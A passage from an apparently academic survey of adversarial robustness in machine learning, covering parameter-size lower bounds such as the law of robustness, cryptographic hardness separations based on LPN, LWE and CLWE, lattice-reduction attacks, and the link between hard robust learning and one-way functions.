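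The theorem only weakly supports that conjecture, because the hard table is arbitrary. Its entries at different grid points are unrelated, so a learner would also need exponentially many examples, as it would for the widely separated, randomly labelled points in the discussion of sample sizes. For the conjecture to hold, natural classes would have to resemble such a table once their fragile features were removed. People recognise slightly altered digits with far fewer than 10^91 neurons, which suggests that digits do not resemble one.

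Li and colleagues also study data on a smooth surface of dimension k, much smaller than d. They cite earlier work that reduced MNIST images to about ten numbers each. For such data, the number of parameters that suffice is exponential in k rather than d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. With ε = 0.1, a radius of ε/2 and unspecified constants set to 1, the bound falls from about 10^1020 for general data at d = 784 to about 10^183 for k = 10, which is still too large to be usable. They also prove a lower bound that is exponential in k when ε is small enough. Both results assume that the adversary moves images only along the surface. Ordinary attacks move images off it, so the result for low-dimensional data does not cover them.

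### Why smooth fitting takes about nd parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a different argument that does not rely on a specially chosen table. They consider a function that fits n noisy data points in d dimensions, and measure its smoothness by its Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the length of the change in the input. Fitting n points usually takes about n parameters, but they prove that fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

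In the simplest case, the labels are random coin flips, +1 or −1, and the function must match all of them.

1. In high dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant on most of the data. This property, called isoperimetry, means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian points of typical length 1 satisfy this with c = 1.
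2. The average of the function is at least 1 away from +1 or from −1. The function therefore takes one of these two values with probability at most 2e^(−d/(2cL²)).
3. About half of the n points have that label. The probability that one fixed function fits all the data is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
4. A collection of M functions contains one that fits with probability at most M times this. For a good chance of success, log M must be of order nd/L².
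5. By the same rounding argument as for generative models, a family with p bounded parameters behaves like a finite list with log M of order p, up to logarithmic factors.

Therefore, p must be at least about nd/L². Equivalently, any function that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p).

For example, let d = 10,000, n = 1,000 and L = 2. A fixed function takes the rarer label with probability below 10^(−542). About 500 points have this label, so the function fits the data with probability below about 10^(−271,000). The family must therefore contain at least 10^271,000 functions. If ten decimal digits describe each parameter well enough, the family needs at least 27,100 parameters, or 27 per data point. The formula nd/L² gives a larger figure, 2.5 million, because it leaves out constant factors and the digits per parameter.

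For a constant L, about nd parameters are also enough. The construction puts a smooth bump of height y_i at each x_i, and each bump falls to 0 at distance 1. Random points in high dimensions are almost always more than 1 apart, so the sum of the bumps fits every label. Each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its height, so the n bumps need n(d + 1) parameters.

The general theorem covers approximate fits and has several conditions:

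- **The labels are noisy, and the function fits them better than the noise level.** If σ² is the average variance of the label for a given input, the mean squared error on the training data must be below σ² by some margin. Without noise, the family might contain a single smooth function that is right everywhere, and no lower bound on size could hold.
- **The inputs satisfy isoperimetry**, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
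- **The parameters have at most polynomial size**, and small changes to them change the function only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with enormous weights that violates the law.
- **The dimension is large** compared with a quantity that depends on L, the noise and the margin.

The first condition limits how the law applies to classification. A learner can stop before it fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that this might avoid the need for a large network. In the tasks constructed in earlier sections, the input determines the class exactly, so there is no noise and the law does not apply.

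The Lipschitz constant is also a stricter measure than robust accuracy. One steep slope far from every sample makes the constant large without causing any robust errors. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data as an open problem.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, came closer to classification by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from a sample to the decision boundary. For a finite family of classifiers, let p be the logarithm of the family's size. They prove that a classifier with a training error well below the best error the family can achieve on new data has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)). With p close to n, this is about 1/√d, so a constant distance again takes about nd parameters. Their proof also needs isoperimetry and a best achievable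 error above 0. Infinite families require an additional assumption about how confidently the network assigns its scores.

Other work relaxes the remaining conditions, but still concerns functions that fit noise. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang prove a version for more general data, still with bounded weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the bound on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though the result is weaker by a logarithmic factor. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. At a typical point on a kink, no other kink can cancel the change in slope, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of every kink even if the weights are huge. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and more kinds of data,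 including samples that depend on one another.

### Memorising a training set robustly

Results on robust memorisation assume no noise and bound the number of parameters a network needs to fit any N labelled points in d dimensions, together with a ball around each point. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, state their bounds in terms of ρ, the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At ρ = 0, the network only has to fit the points, and at ρ = 1, two balls of different classes touch.

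Ordinary memorisation takes about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues prove that robust memorisation takes no more when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d). For N = 60,000 and d = 784, this limit on ρ is about one ten-millionth, which is far too small to be useful. The known bounds are further apart for larger radii. At ρ = 1/2, with the same N and d and with constants set to 1, their lower bound is about 150,000 parameters and their upper bound, Nd²ρ⁴, is about 2.3 billion.

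The lower bound comes mainly from the width of the network's first layer. Suppose the origin is in class 0, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 are in class 1. Each class 1 point is at distance 1 from the origin, so the balls that the network must label correctly have radius ρ/2. A first layer with m units depends on at most m independent directions of the input, so changes perpendicular to them do not affect the output. Projected onto these directions, the d unit vectors have squared lengths that add up to at most m, so at least one of them lands within √(m/d) of the origin. If √(m/d) is less than ρ, the projected ball around that point overlaps the one around the origin, and the network cannot label both balls correctly. The first layer therefore needs at least ρ²d units, each with d weights. For d = 784 and ρ = 1/2, this is 196 units and 153,664 weights, whereas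 a narrow first layer is enough to fit the 785 points without robustness.

Earlier upper bounds were higher. Kim and colleagues derive a bound of about Nd² for every ρ below 1 from a 2024 construction by Yu and colleagues, and a bound of about N for ρ below 1/√d from a 2025 construction by Egosi and colleagues. These figures count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros. Li and colleagues count only the nonzero weights, so their figure of Nd for half the maximum radius can be lower.

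Memorisation bounds show that fitting a training set robustly can require a larger network than fitting it accurately if the points are badly arranged. Typical training sets may not be arranged this way, and memorising a training set does not guarantee robustness on new data.

### Measurements of size and robustness

In the best-known early measurement, Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks on MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke read the results as showing that robust accuracy on test images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

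Bubeck and Sellke compared these sizes with nd, in what they called a highly speculative exercise. They replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they assumed an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values and arrived at 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. But the estimate depends heavily on the dimension. They also cited a study that puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which makes nd only about 560 million, within the range of existing networks.

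In 2026, von Berg and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training data. The wider networks had a larger average distance to the decision boundary, though the gain levelled off. This agrees with the direction of their theorem. But they did not train the networks to be robust, and the fully connected networks reached only around 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

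*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across existing vision models, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the average attack success rate. This average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects and common image corruptions. Such an average is a poor guide to worst-case robustness, since the plain sum in Nakkiran's first example withstands random noise almost perfectly but fails against an adversary.

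Networks with the same number of parameters can also differ in complexity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that adjusting image classifiers towards more complex functions tended to make them more robust to attacks that use the network's gradients. Adjusting them towards simpler functions could also improve robustness to an attack that uses only the network's output scores. The first finding fits Nakkiran's hypothesis, but the difference between attacks makes it hard to generalize.

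Results for language models are mixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compares 21 models that learn a task from examples in their prompt and finds that models with more capacity tend to tolerate larger adversarial changes to the prompt. There are exceptions, such as a 3-billion-parameter model that did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one. Models that did the task poorly on unaltered prompts had almost no robustness at any size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests reward models, which score the quality of a text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased.

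The results may be irregular partly because few of these models had been trained against attacks. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for relevant documents. Their robustness improved smoothly with size when they were trained adversarially, but followed no clear trend otherwise.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on adversarial training of text classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models. The compute needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew roughly as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training. The compute for the original training grows faster, so adversarial training shrinks relative to it as models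 get larger. However, the same fit implies that smaller models reached the target with less adversarial training in absolute terms, so a shortage of parameters was not the obstacle at this level of robustness.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that letting a trained model do more computation per input can also make it much more robust, provided that its training prepared it to use the extra computation for this purpose. Models that performed better on unaltered inputs did not necessarily perform better under attack. If extra steps can partly replace extra parameters, the number of parameters does not fully measure a classifier's complexity.

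These experiments cannot establish that robust networks must be large, because each one shows only what a particular training method found at each size. If small networks do badly, there may be no small robust network, or the method may have failed to find one. A single small network that is robust on new data would show that large size is not necessary. Researchers could look for one by training a large robust network and compressing it. Bubeck and Sellke prove that their law still holds for compressed networks that fit noisy labels smoothly, but the proof does not cover classifiers that do not fit the noise.

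### Small robust classifiers that no efficient learner finds

A task can require a larger classifier for robustness and still be easy to learn. In Nakkiran's first example, the robust classifier is more complex than any linear rule, but it just rounds the coordinates and adds them up, so a programmer who knows how the data arise can write it down immediately.

Even if a network is large enough to be robust, training may not make it robust. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial task in which a classifier must use both simple and more complex features to be fully robust at larger perturbation radii. Adversarial training of large networks at those radii produced classifiers that were right only half the time, even on unaltered inputs. This result does not show that the task is hard to learn, because another training method might succeed.

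If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can find a robust classifier for the pseudorandom-function task of Degwekar and colleagues. Yet a polynomial-size circuit with the key k built in is a robust classifier. A ReLU network can imitate this circuit gate by gate, since max(0, a + b − 1) is the AND of two bits a and b, and 1 − a is the negation of a. A network with roughly one unit per gate and the key k in its parameters is therefore robust. Its size does not depend on the number of training examples, unlike the nd parameters needed to fit noise smoothly. Training a network a thousand times larger would not help an efficient learner, because the hardness proof limits the size of the learner's classifier only by requiring it to run in polynomial time.

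## What the separations assume, and how well the assumptions hold

Every hardness proof in the preceding sections either restricts the learner or assumes that some well-studied problem is hard, except the proof for the task built from an arbitrary average-case hard function. The table lists the restriction or assumption behind each of the main tasks that have an efficient robust classifier.

| Task | Basis for hardness | Radius of the efficient robust classifier | What would undermine it |
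|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | learners limited to statistical queries | up to nearly √(log d), on samples of length about √d | an efficient learner that uses individual examples |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | one-way functions exist | m/8 flips in m bits | a way to invert every efficiently computable function |
| Trapdoor generator | quadratic residuosity | a constant number of flips, or a constant share with a code | an efficient way to recognise squares modulo N |
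| Codewords with sparse checks | LPN with about √n/3 errors in 8n bits | √n flips in 8n bits | an efficient decoder for random codes at this noise level |
| Lattice points with a trapdoor | LWE with noise of about q/n² | q/4m in every entry | an efficient way to tell noisy lattice points from random lists |

The SQ lower bound is an unconditional theorem, but an efficient learner outside the SQ model would make it irrelevant in practice. The assumptions in the other rows could turn out to be false. The safest is that one-way functions exist, because each of the other three assumptions implies it. The pseudorandom-function task therefore stays hard if any one of those three is true, provided its designer builds F_k from the corresponding problem.

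### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Anyone who can factor N can recognise squares modulo N, so the quadratic residuosity assumption is false for a learner with such a computer, and the hardness proof for the trapdoor generator fails. The RSA task of Gourdeau and colleagues and the permutation that raises a number to a power modulo a prime, both from earlier sections, have the same weakness.

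Nobody has found a comparable algorithm for LPN or LWE. LWE-based systems were central to an effort by NIST, the US standards agency, to replace encryption that quantum computers could break (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022, *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*). NIST published its first standards for the replacements in 2024.

A quantum computer would not help an SQ learner that receives the same answers, because the lower bound counts queries and already allows unlimited computation between them.

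### The best known attacks on LPN and LWE

In 2019, Degwekar and colleagues listed two algorithms as the best known for LPN. One, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^O(n/log n) and needs about as many noisy equations. The other, by Lyubashevsky, needs only polynomially many equations but takes time 2^O(n/log log n). With constants set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, the first takes about 2^100 steps at n = 1,000 and the second about 2^300. The first algorithm needs more equations than the classification task provides, because a string supplies only 8n equations about its codeword.

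These running times are for noise that affects a constant fraction of the bits. The task with an efficient robust classifier has much less noise, and this makes it easier to attack. Its trapdoor is a matrix E with n rows, each of which is a check on only t ≈ √n/3 positions. A learner can look for these rows as follows:

1. Choose 2n of the 8n positions at random.
2. Use Gaussian elimination to rewrite the 2n known checks so that each covers exactly one of the chosen positions, a different one each time.
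3. Look for a check that covers unusually few positions in total.

A row of E appears in the rewritten list if exactly one of its t positions is among the chosen ones, which happens with probability about (t/4)·(3/4)^(t−1). The number of runs therefore grows roughly like (4/3)^(√n/3), faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2^n. A single row is enough to defeat the adversary in the hardness proof. That adversary flips t random bits, which changes the parity of a given sparse check only about 1.4% of the time, so one such check classifies more than 98% of the altered samples correctly.

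For this simple attack to need 2^80 runs, n would have to be about 590,000. Each sample would then have 4.7 million bits, and the efficient robust classifier would tolerate 768 flips, or 0.016% of the string. Resisting better attacks would require a larger n.

For LWE with a secret of ℓ numbers and a modulus and noise polynomial in ℓ, Gupte and colleagues report the common belief that no algorithm succeeds in time 2^(ℓ^c) for any c < 1. Less noise can again make the problem easier. An algorithm by Arora and Ge takes time roughly exponential in the square of the noise, measured in integer units. In the task of Degwekar and colleagues, the modulus is q = n³ and the noise has a standard deviation of q/n² = n, so the exponent would be about n² and the attack would be slower than trying every secret.

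Besides failed attacks, a reduction from lattice problems supports the belief that LWE is hard. In 2005, Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a polynomial factor. The quantum algorithm would work for every lattice, even though LWE concerns random instances. The proof requires noise of at least about 2√n, a condition the classification task meets. For that task's parameters, the approximation factor is about n³, ignoring logarithms.

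### Lattice reduction against a statistical-query bound

The hardness of the hidden-direction task has weaker support, because a problem that is hard for SQ algorithms can be easy for others. For example, Gaussian elimination learns parities from noiseless examples, which no efficient SQ algorithm can do. Bubeck and colleagues knew of this exception but did not expect one for their task, which uses real numbers. In 2018, the only problems known to combine exponential SQ hardness with a polynomial-time algorithm involved linear equations over finite fields, and they wrote that an efficient algorithm for their task would be a "remarkable breakthrough". They also expected nearest-neighbour classification, which is not an SQ method, to need exponentially many samples, because the two classes share so many moments that distances to one class are distributed almost exactly like distances to the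 other.

In December 2021, two groups independently found an efficient algorithm for a close relative of this task, in which the samples take isolated values, without noise, along one hidden direction v. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, and Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, both used the LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982), which finds short vectors in a lattice.

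The attack is easiest to follow when the hidden values are whole numbers. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation c₁x₁ + ⋯ + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, and the learner can compute the coefficients from the samples. Taking the inner product with v gives

c₁n₁ + ⋯ + c_(d+1)n_(d+1) = 0, where n_i = ⟨v, x_i⟩.

The vector v is unknown, but the n_i are whole numbers, and a list of random-looking real coefficients has hardly any linear relations with small whole numbers. LLL finds the right one, which gives the n_i. The equations ⟨v, x_i⟩ = n_i then determine v up to sign.

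Suppose the samples in two dimensions are x₁ = (0.2, 1.1), x₂ = (−1.56, −0.08) and x₃ = (1.44, 1.42), which satisfy −2.1x₁ + 1.3x₂ + 1.7x₃ = 0. The shortest nonzero integer solution of −2.1n₁ + 1.3n₂ + 1.7n₃ = 0 is (1, −1, 2), up to sign. The next independent solution, (7, 10, 1), is five times as long. Solving ⟨v, x₁⟩ = 1 and ⟨v, x₂⟩ = −1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), and ⟨v, x₃⟩ is then 2, which matches the third entry.

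Diakonikolas and Kane extend the method to any k known values, including those with no common spacing, so it covers the zeros of a Hermite polynomial. The 2024 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that the same unblurred data is hard for SQ learners. Together, these results give a real-valued example of the kind that Bubeck and colleagues thought would be very surprising.

The attack also beats other kinds of lower bound. When the hidden values are ±1, as in class 0 of the small example with two and three points, earlier efficient methods needed about d² samples. Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimisation methods, suggested that no efficient method could do much better. Zadik and colleagues recover the direction from d + 1 samples and prove that no method can do it with d − 1.

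### Why the blur stops the attack

Bubeck and colleagues' task adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/m² to the hidden values. If each ⟨v, x_i⟩ is only close to a whole number, the correct list n₁, …, n_(d+1) satisfies the relation only approximately, and other lists may satisfy it equally well by chance.

LLL makes this worse, because it guarantees a short vector only up to a factor exponential in d. At least 2^Ω(d²) lists of integers fall within that range, and one of them will probably satisfy the relation to within about 2^(−Ω(d²)) by accident, so the noise has to be smaller than that. Diakonikolas and Kane tolerate more noise by taking 2d samples, which satisfy d independent relations at once. Accidental solutions to all d relations are rarer, so the method works with noise up to about 2^(−Ω(d)).

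This applies to whole numbers. For k values with no common spacing, the theorem of Zadik and colleagues requires noise below 2^(−Ω(dk²)). With d = 1,000, m = 10 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the limit for one of the classes is 2^(−100,000). The blur has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is far too much noise for the attack to work. Zadik and colleagues agree that their method does not get around the known SQ bounds for layers of non-negligible thickness.

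Gaussian elimination has the same limitation, since it does not solve learning parity with noise (LPN). An SQ bound seems to be better evidence of hardness when the data contain this kind of noise. Diakonikolas and Kane suggest the same for low-degree polynomials.

Ordinary training can also fall outside the SQ model. For a linear model with squared error, the gradient on a single example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so one step can reveal the whole example. In theory, gradient descent with precise enough arithmetic and small enough batches can train a specially designed network to imitate any efficient learner, including one that performs Gaussian elimination. With large batches and coarser gradients, it is no more powerful than an SQ learner. The SQ bound is therefore a better guide to typical training than to what gradient descent can do in theory.

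### Hidden directions and LWE

Showing that one attack fails does not rule out others. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) connected hidden directions to lattice problems, answering a question that Bubeck and colleagues had left open.

In continuous LWE, or CLWE, each sample is a pair (y, z). The vector y is Gaussian noise in d dimensions, and z is

γ⟨y, w⟩ + a little noise, modulo 1,

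where w is a secret unit vector and γ is a known number. If γ = 10 and ⟨y, w⟩ = 0.537, for example, z is about 0.37. The problem is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y.

Keeping only the samples with z close to 0 leaves values of y that lie in thin layers perpendicular to w, about 1/γ apart. These are the parallel pancakes of the SQ lower bound, except that they are equally spaced instead of placed at the zeros of a Hermite polynomial. Equal spacing matches the Gaussian moments very closely, though not exactly. If infinitely thin layers are half a standard deviation apart and have Gaussian weights, the variance along w differs from 1 by about 10^(−32).

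Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the same lattice problems as in Regev's theorem. The main step turns a lattice problem into a hidden direction. A simple case uses the whole numbers as the lattice and asks how far 3.02 is from the nearest one. Multiplying 3.02 by 17 gives 51.34, which is 0.34 modulo 1. This is 17 times the unknown offset 0.02, because 17 times 3 is a whole number and drops out. In many dimensions, the offset is a vector, random lattice vectors replace 17, and the remainders are inner products with the offset, modulo 1. Adding Gaussian noise hides the vectors' lattice origin and produces CLWE samples whose secret direction is that of the offset. An algorithm that recognises CLWE samples can then guide a search for the offset.

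The proof requires γ to be at least 2√d in Bruna and colleagues' units. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the layers can be at most about 1.25/√d apart. Gupte and colleagues later reduced ordinary LWE directly to CLWE. Their reduction allows much wider spacing and replaces the quantum argument with a classical one, so CLWE is hard even if lattice problems are hard only for classical computers. They also reduced CLWE to LWE when the secret comes from a discrete set.

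These results also test how well an SQ bound predicts hardness for other learners. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that estimating the density of a mixture of g Gaussians in d dimensions takes d^Ω(g) queries, which is more than polynomial as soon as g grows with d. Known algorithms take polynomial time only when g is constant. Bruna and colleagues showed that no efficient learner exists for about √d components if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Gupte and colleagues extended this to (log d)^(1+c) components, for any c > 0, if LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve. Under these assumptions, the SQ bound correctly predicts hardness for almost the whole range of g that grows with d.

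The CLWE results make it possible to build a task that is similar to the original and hard for every efficient learner, but they do not show that the original task, with Hermite spacing, is hard for all of them.

### A robust task from layers offset by half a period

The following classification task is derived from the CLWE results. For each CLWE sample (y, z), y belongs to class 0 if z is close to 0 and to class 1 if z is close to 1/2. All other samples are discarded. Along the secret direction, class 0 then lies near the multiples of 1/γ, and class 1 lies near the midpoints between them.

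If z were unrelated to y, both classes would consist of the same Gaussian noise, and no learner could do better than chance. Suppose an efficient learner did noticeably better than chance on the two sets of layers. We could then train it on labelled samples made from any set of pairs and tell from its accuracy on fresh samples whether the pairs were CLWE samples. So if CLWE is hard, no efficient learner can separate the classes.

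With one secret direction, the layers of different classes are only 1/(2γ) apart. Repeating the signal in k perpendicular directions, as Bubeck and colleagues do, increases the distance between the classes to √k/(2γ). Bruna and colleagues show that CLWE hardness extends to several directions by replacing the secret directions with Gaussian noise one at a time, and the same argument works for both classes together. A classifier that knows the directions can easily find the nearer class, because it can treat each direction separately. Picking that class tolerates changes of length up to about √k/(4γ). Noise of 1% of a period lowers this radius by only about 4%.

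The table shows the radius for k = d/2, when samples have length about √d. Here, c stands for any small positive constant.

| Assumption | Spacing parameter γ | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | about 0.8√d | about 0.2 |
| LWE takes more than polynomial time | d^c | of order d^(1/2 − c) |
| LWE takes nearly exponential time | (log d)^(1/2 + c) · log log d | of order √d / ((log d)^(1/2 + c) · log log d) |

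The values of γ are for coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. The last two radii are far larger than the √(log d) radius in the original SQ theorem and close to the length of the samples. A giveaway coordinate again makes ordinary learning easy, so the result is a separation against all efficient learners that holds for real-valued data and a large radius.

The layers cannot be much further apart than in the last row. Bruna and colleagues give a simple algorithm that finds the secret direction from the covariance matrix in time roughly exponential in γ², which would be polynomial if γ were of order √(log d).

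Wider spacing also weakens the underlying LWE problem. Gupte and colleagues obtain a small γ, of order √(s·log d), by using secret directions with only s nonzero coordinates. Such a direction contains about s·log₂(d/s) bits of information, which must be well above the ℓ·log₂ q bits in the LWE secret. For d = 1,000,000, a secret of 500 numbers modulo 4,096 contains 6,000 bits. With s = 2,000, the direction contains about 18,000 bits, and γ is about 166 if the unspecified constant is 1. The radius is then about 1, on samples of Euclidean length 1,000. This is still below √(log d), which is about 3.7 here, although the radius exceeds √(log d) asymptotically.

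### Whether P ≠ NP would be enough

All the cryptographic assumptions in the first table imply that P ≠ NP, but nobody knows how to derive them from P ≠ NP alone. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. But a learner only has to do well on most samples from a particular distribution, and these may be much easier than the worst case. Zadik and colleagues note that it seems impossible with current techniques to base the hardness of such average-case problems on P ≠ NP.

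A further difficulty is that every training example in a classification task with efficiently generated data comes with its class, so generating hard instances without their solutions is not enough. Degwekar and colleagues explain that a problem in NP is hard on average if one can generate hard instances of it, whereas a one-way function lets one generate them together with their solutions.

NP-hardness limits learners that must output a particular kind of classifier. For example, suppose the true rule is an OR of three terms, each an AND of input bits or their negations. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. But every such rule can also be written as an AND of ORs with at most three inputs each, and an efficient learner can find a good rule in that form. A robust learner may output any efficient classifier, so hardness for one form does not produce a separation.

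The lattice problems behind LWE do concern the worst case, but they are probably not NP-hard. The LWE task relies on the hardness of estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a factor of about n³. Estimating that length to within a factor of √n or more is in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. If it were NP-hard, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

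The conversion by Gourdeau and colleagues works for any hard PAC problem, so cryptographic assumptions would be unnecessary if someone proved that P ≠ NP makes some PAC problem hard even for learners with a free choice of output. Such a proof would not be enough for the stronger kind of hardness, in which a single adversary defeats every efficient learner. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with this stronger hardness yields one-way functions, so basing such a task on P ≠ NP would also base one-way functions on P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

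### From asymptotic bounds to actual sizes

All these hardness results are asymptotic. They describe how difficulty grows with the dimension or input length, so a task could still be easy at every size anyone would use.

The pseudorandom-function task is the easiest to build at a realistic size. A designer could use the AES cipher with a secret 128-bit key and let F_k(x) be the first bit of the encryption of a 128-bit string x. The message to encode then has 129 bits. If the unspecified constant in the length of Guruswami and Indyk's code is 1, the encoded string has about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, and the classifier with the key tolerates more than 8,000 flips. Cryptanalysts have found no attack on AES much faster than trying all 2^128 keys since it became a standard in 2001. That record is the evidence that the task is hard to learn without the key, because the asymptotic theorem does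 not apply to a cipher of fixed size.

The LWE task is also plausibly hard at a manageable size, since real lattice-based encryption uses secrets of about 500 to 1,000 numbers or more. But at n = 1,000, the efficient robust classifier tolerates changes of less than 0.001% of each entry's range.

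## Why a hard-to-learn robust task would yield cryptography

The constructions so far use a cryptographic assumption to build a task that is hard to learn robustly. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that a task hard enough to learn robustly can be used to build a one-way function. They call this a win-win because either efficient learners can find robust classifiers, or cryptographers gain a new source of one-way functions.

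### From two altered classes to a one-way function

The theorem has two conditions. First, some classifier R must be correct throughout the ball of radius ε around at least 90% of the samples of each class. Second, a single efficient procedure P must change each sample by at most ε so that any classifier an efficient learner outputs is right on at most 60% of the altered samples.

Let D0′ and D1′ be the two classes after P has altered every sample. R answers 1 on at least 90% of D1′ and on at most 10% of D0′, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.8. No efficient algorithm can answer 1 on D1′ more than 20 percentage points more often than on D0′, because it would then classify more than 60% of the altered samples correctly. R can take any amount of time, because the proof uses it only to bound the total variation distance from below.

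Degwekar and colleagues cite as folklore the last step, which builds a one-way function from such a pair of distributions. One standard proof defines a function f that takes a string of random bits as input. It uses the bits to select a task from the family, generate training examples, choose a class b, and generate one more sample of that class, which P then alters. It outputs the labelled training examples and the altered sample, but not b.

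Suppose an efficient algorithm could invert f by returning a random input among those that lead to a given output. The returned input contains a class, which we can use as a guess for b. If 90% of those inputs have b = 1, the guess is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. At a distance of 0.8, the average success rate is at least this high. But the theorem assumes that efficient learners succeed at most 60% of the time, so no such inverter exists. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that any function that is hard to invert in this sense can be used to build an ordinary one-way function.

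The output includes training examples because the learner sees them too. By the finite-list theorem, polynomially many examples are enough to identify a nearly optimal robust classifier, so not knowing the task reduces the distance of 0.8 only slightly. In the pseudorandom-function task, for example, inverting f means finding a key that fits the training examples.

The exact percentages matter little, because inverting the same output many times and taking the majority class raises the success rate from 82% to nearly 90%. So R only needs to beat every efficient learner on the altered samples by some constant margin.

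The proof barely uses the fact that the perturbations are small. Since P is fixed and efficient, a learner can alter its own training examples with P and treat D0′ and D1′ as an ordinary classification task. Theorists already knew that such tasks are closely tied to cryptography. Liu, Mazor and Pass cite classic results in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* that one-way functions exist exactly when learning polynomial-size circuits is hard on average. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) obtains one-way functions from the hardness of a related problem with a fixed input distribution, although these functions may be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths rather than at all large ones.

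### Why the data must be easy to generate

A one-way function must be easy to compute, so an efficient algorithm must be able to draw both the task and its samples. Degwekar and colleagues do not list this condition in their formal theorem, although they mention samplable distributions in their proof sketch.

The theorem also requires that an efficient algorithm can generate the task's samples. Without this requirement, it would imply that one-way functions exist unconditionally, and hence that P ≠ NP, because the task built from an average-case hard function meets the other two conditions and relies on no unproven assumption. The theorem does not apply to that task because no efficient algorithm can generate its samples.

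If an efficient robust classifier exists but cannot be learned efficiently, then P ≠ NP, even when the data are hard to generate. If P equalled NP, a learner could run robust ERM over all classifiers up to a given size in polynomial time. This involves finding some classifier that, for most of the examples, is correct under all allowed changes, and problems of this "some … for all" form would be solvable in polynomial time. By the finite-list theorem, polynomially many examples would be enough. Showing that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger conclusion than P ≠ NP, requires stronger conditions.

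One of these conditions is that the task be hard on average over the family. The conversion by Gourdeau and colleagues can start from a PAC problem in which different learners fail on different rules, and nobody knows how to get a one-way function from such a problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the same gap in ordinary learning theory, where cryptographic assumptions are stronger than a worst-case hardness result needs. It derives limits on efficient learners from NP-hardness instead, provided that one also counts the examples they use. Similar limits for robust learning might mean that efficient learners need much more data than computationally unbounded ones, without any cryptography.

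### What public-key encryption requires

Degwekar and colleagues describe how a hard-to-learn robust task could provide public-key encryption, as the LPN task does. To encrypt a bit b, the sender draws a sample of class b, alters it with P and sends the result. The recipient recovers b with the robust classifier. An eavesdropper would have to classify altered samples without that classifier.

This requires more than the converse theorem: the sender must be able to generate fresh samples of either class from public information, and the recipient must be able to create a task together with an efficient robust classifier for it. The table shows whether the tasks that Degwekar and colleagues constructed or repaired meet these conditions.

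| Task | Public can generate samples of a chosen class | Designer has an efficient robust classifier | Gives public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codewords with sparse checks (LPN) | yes | yes | yes |
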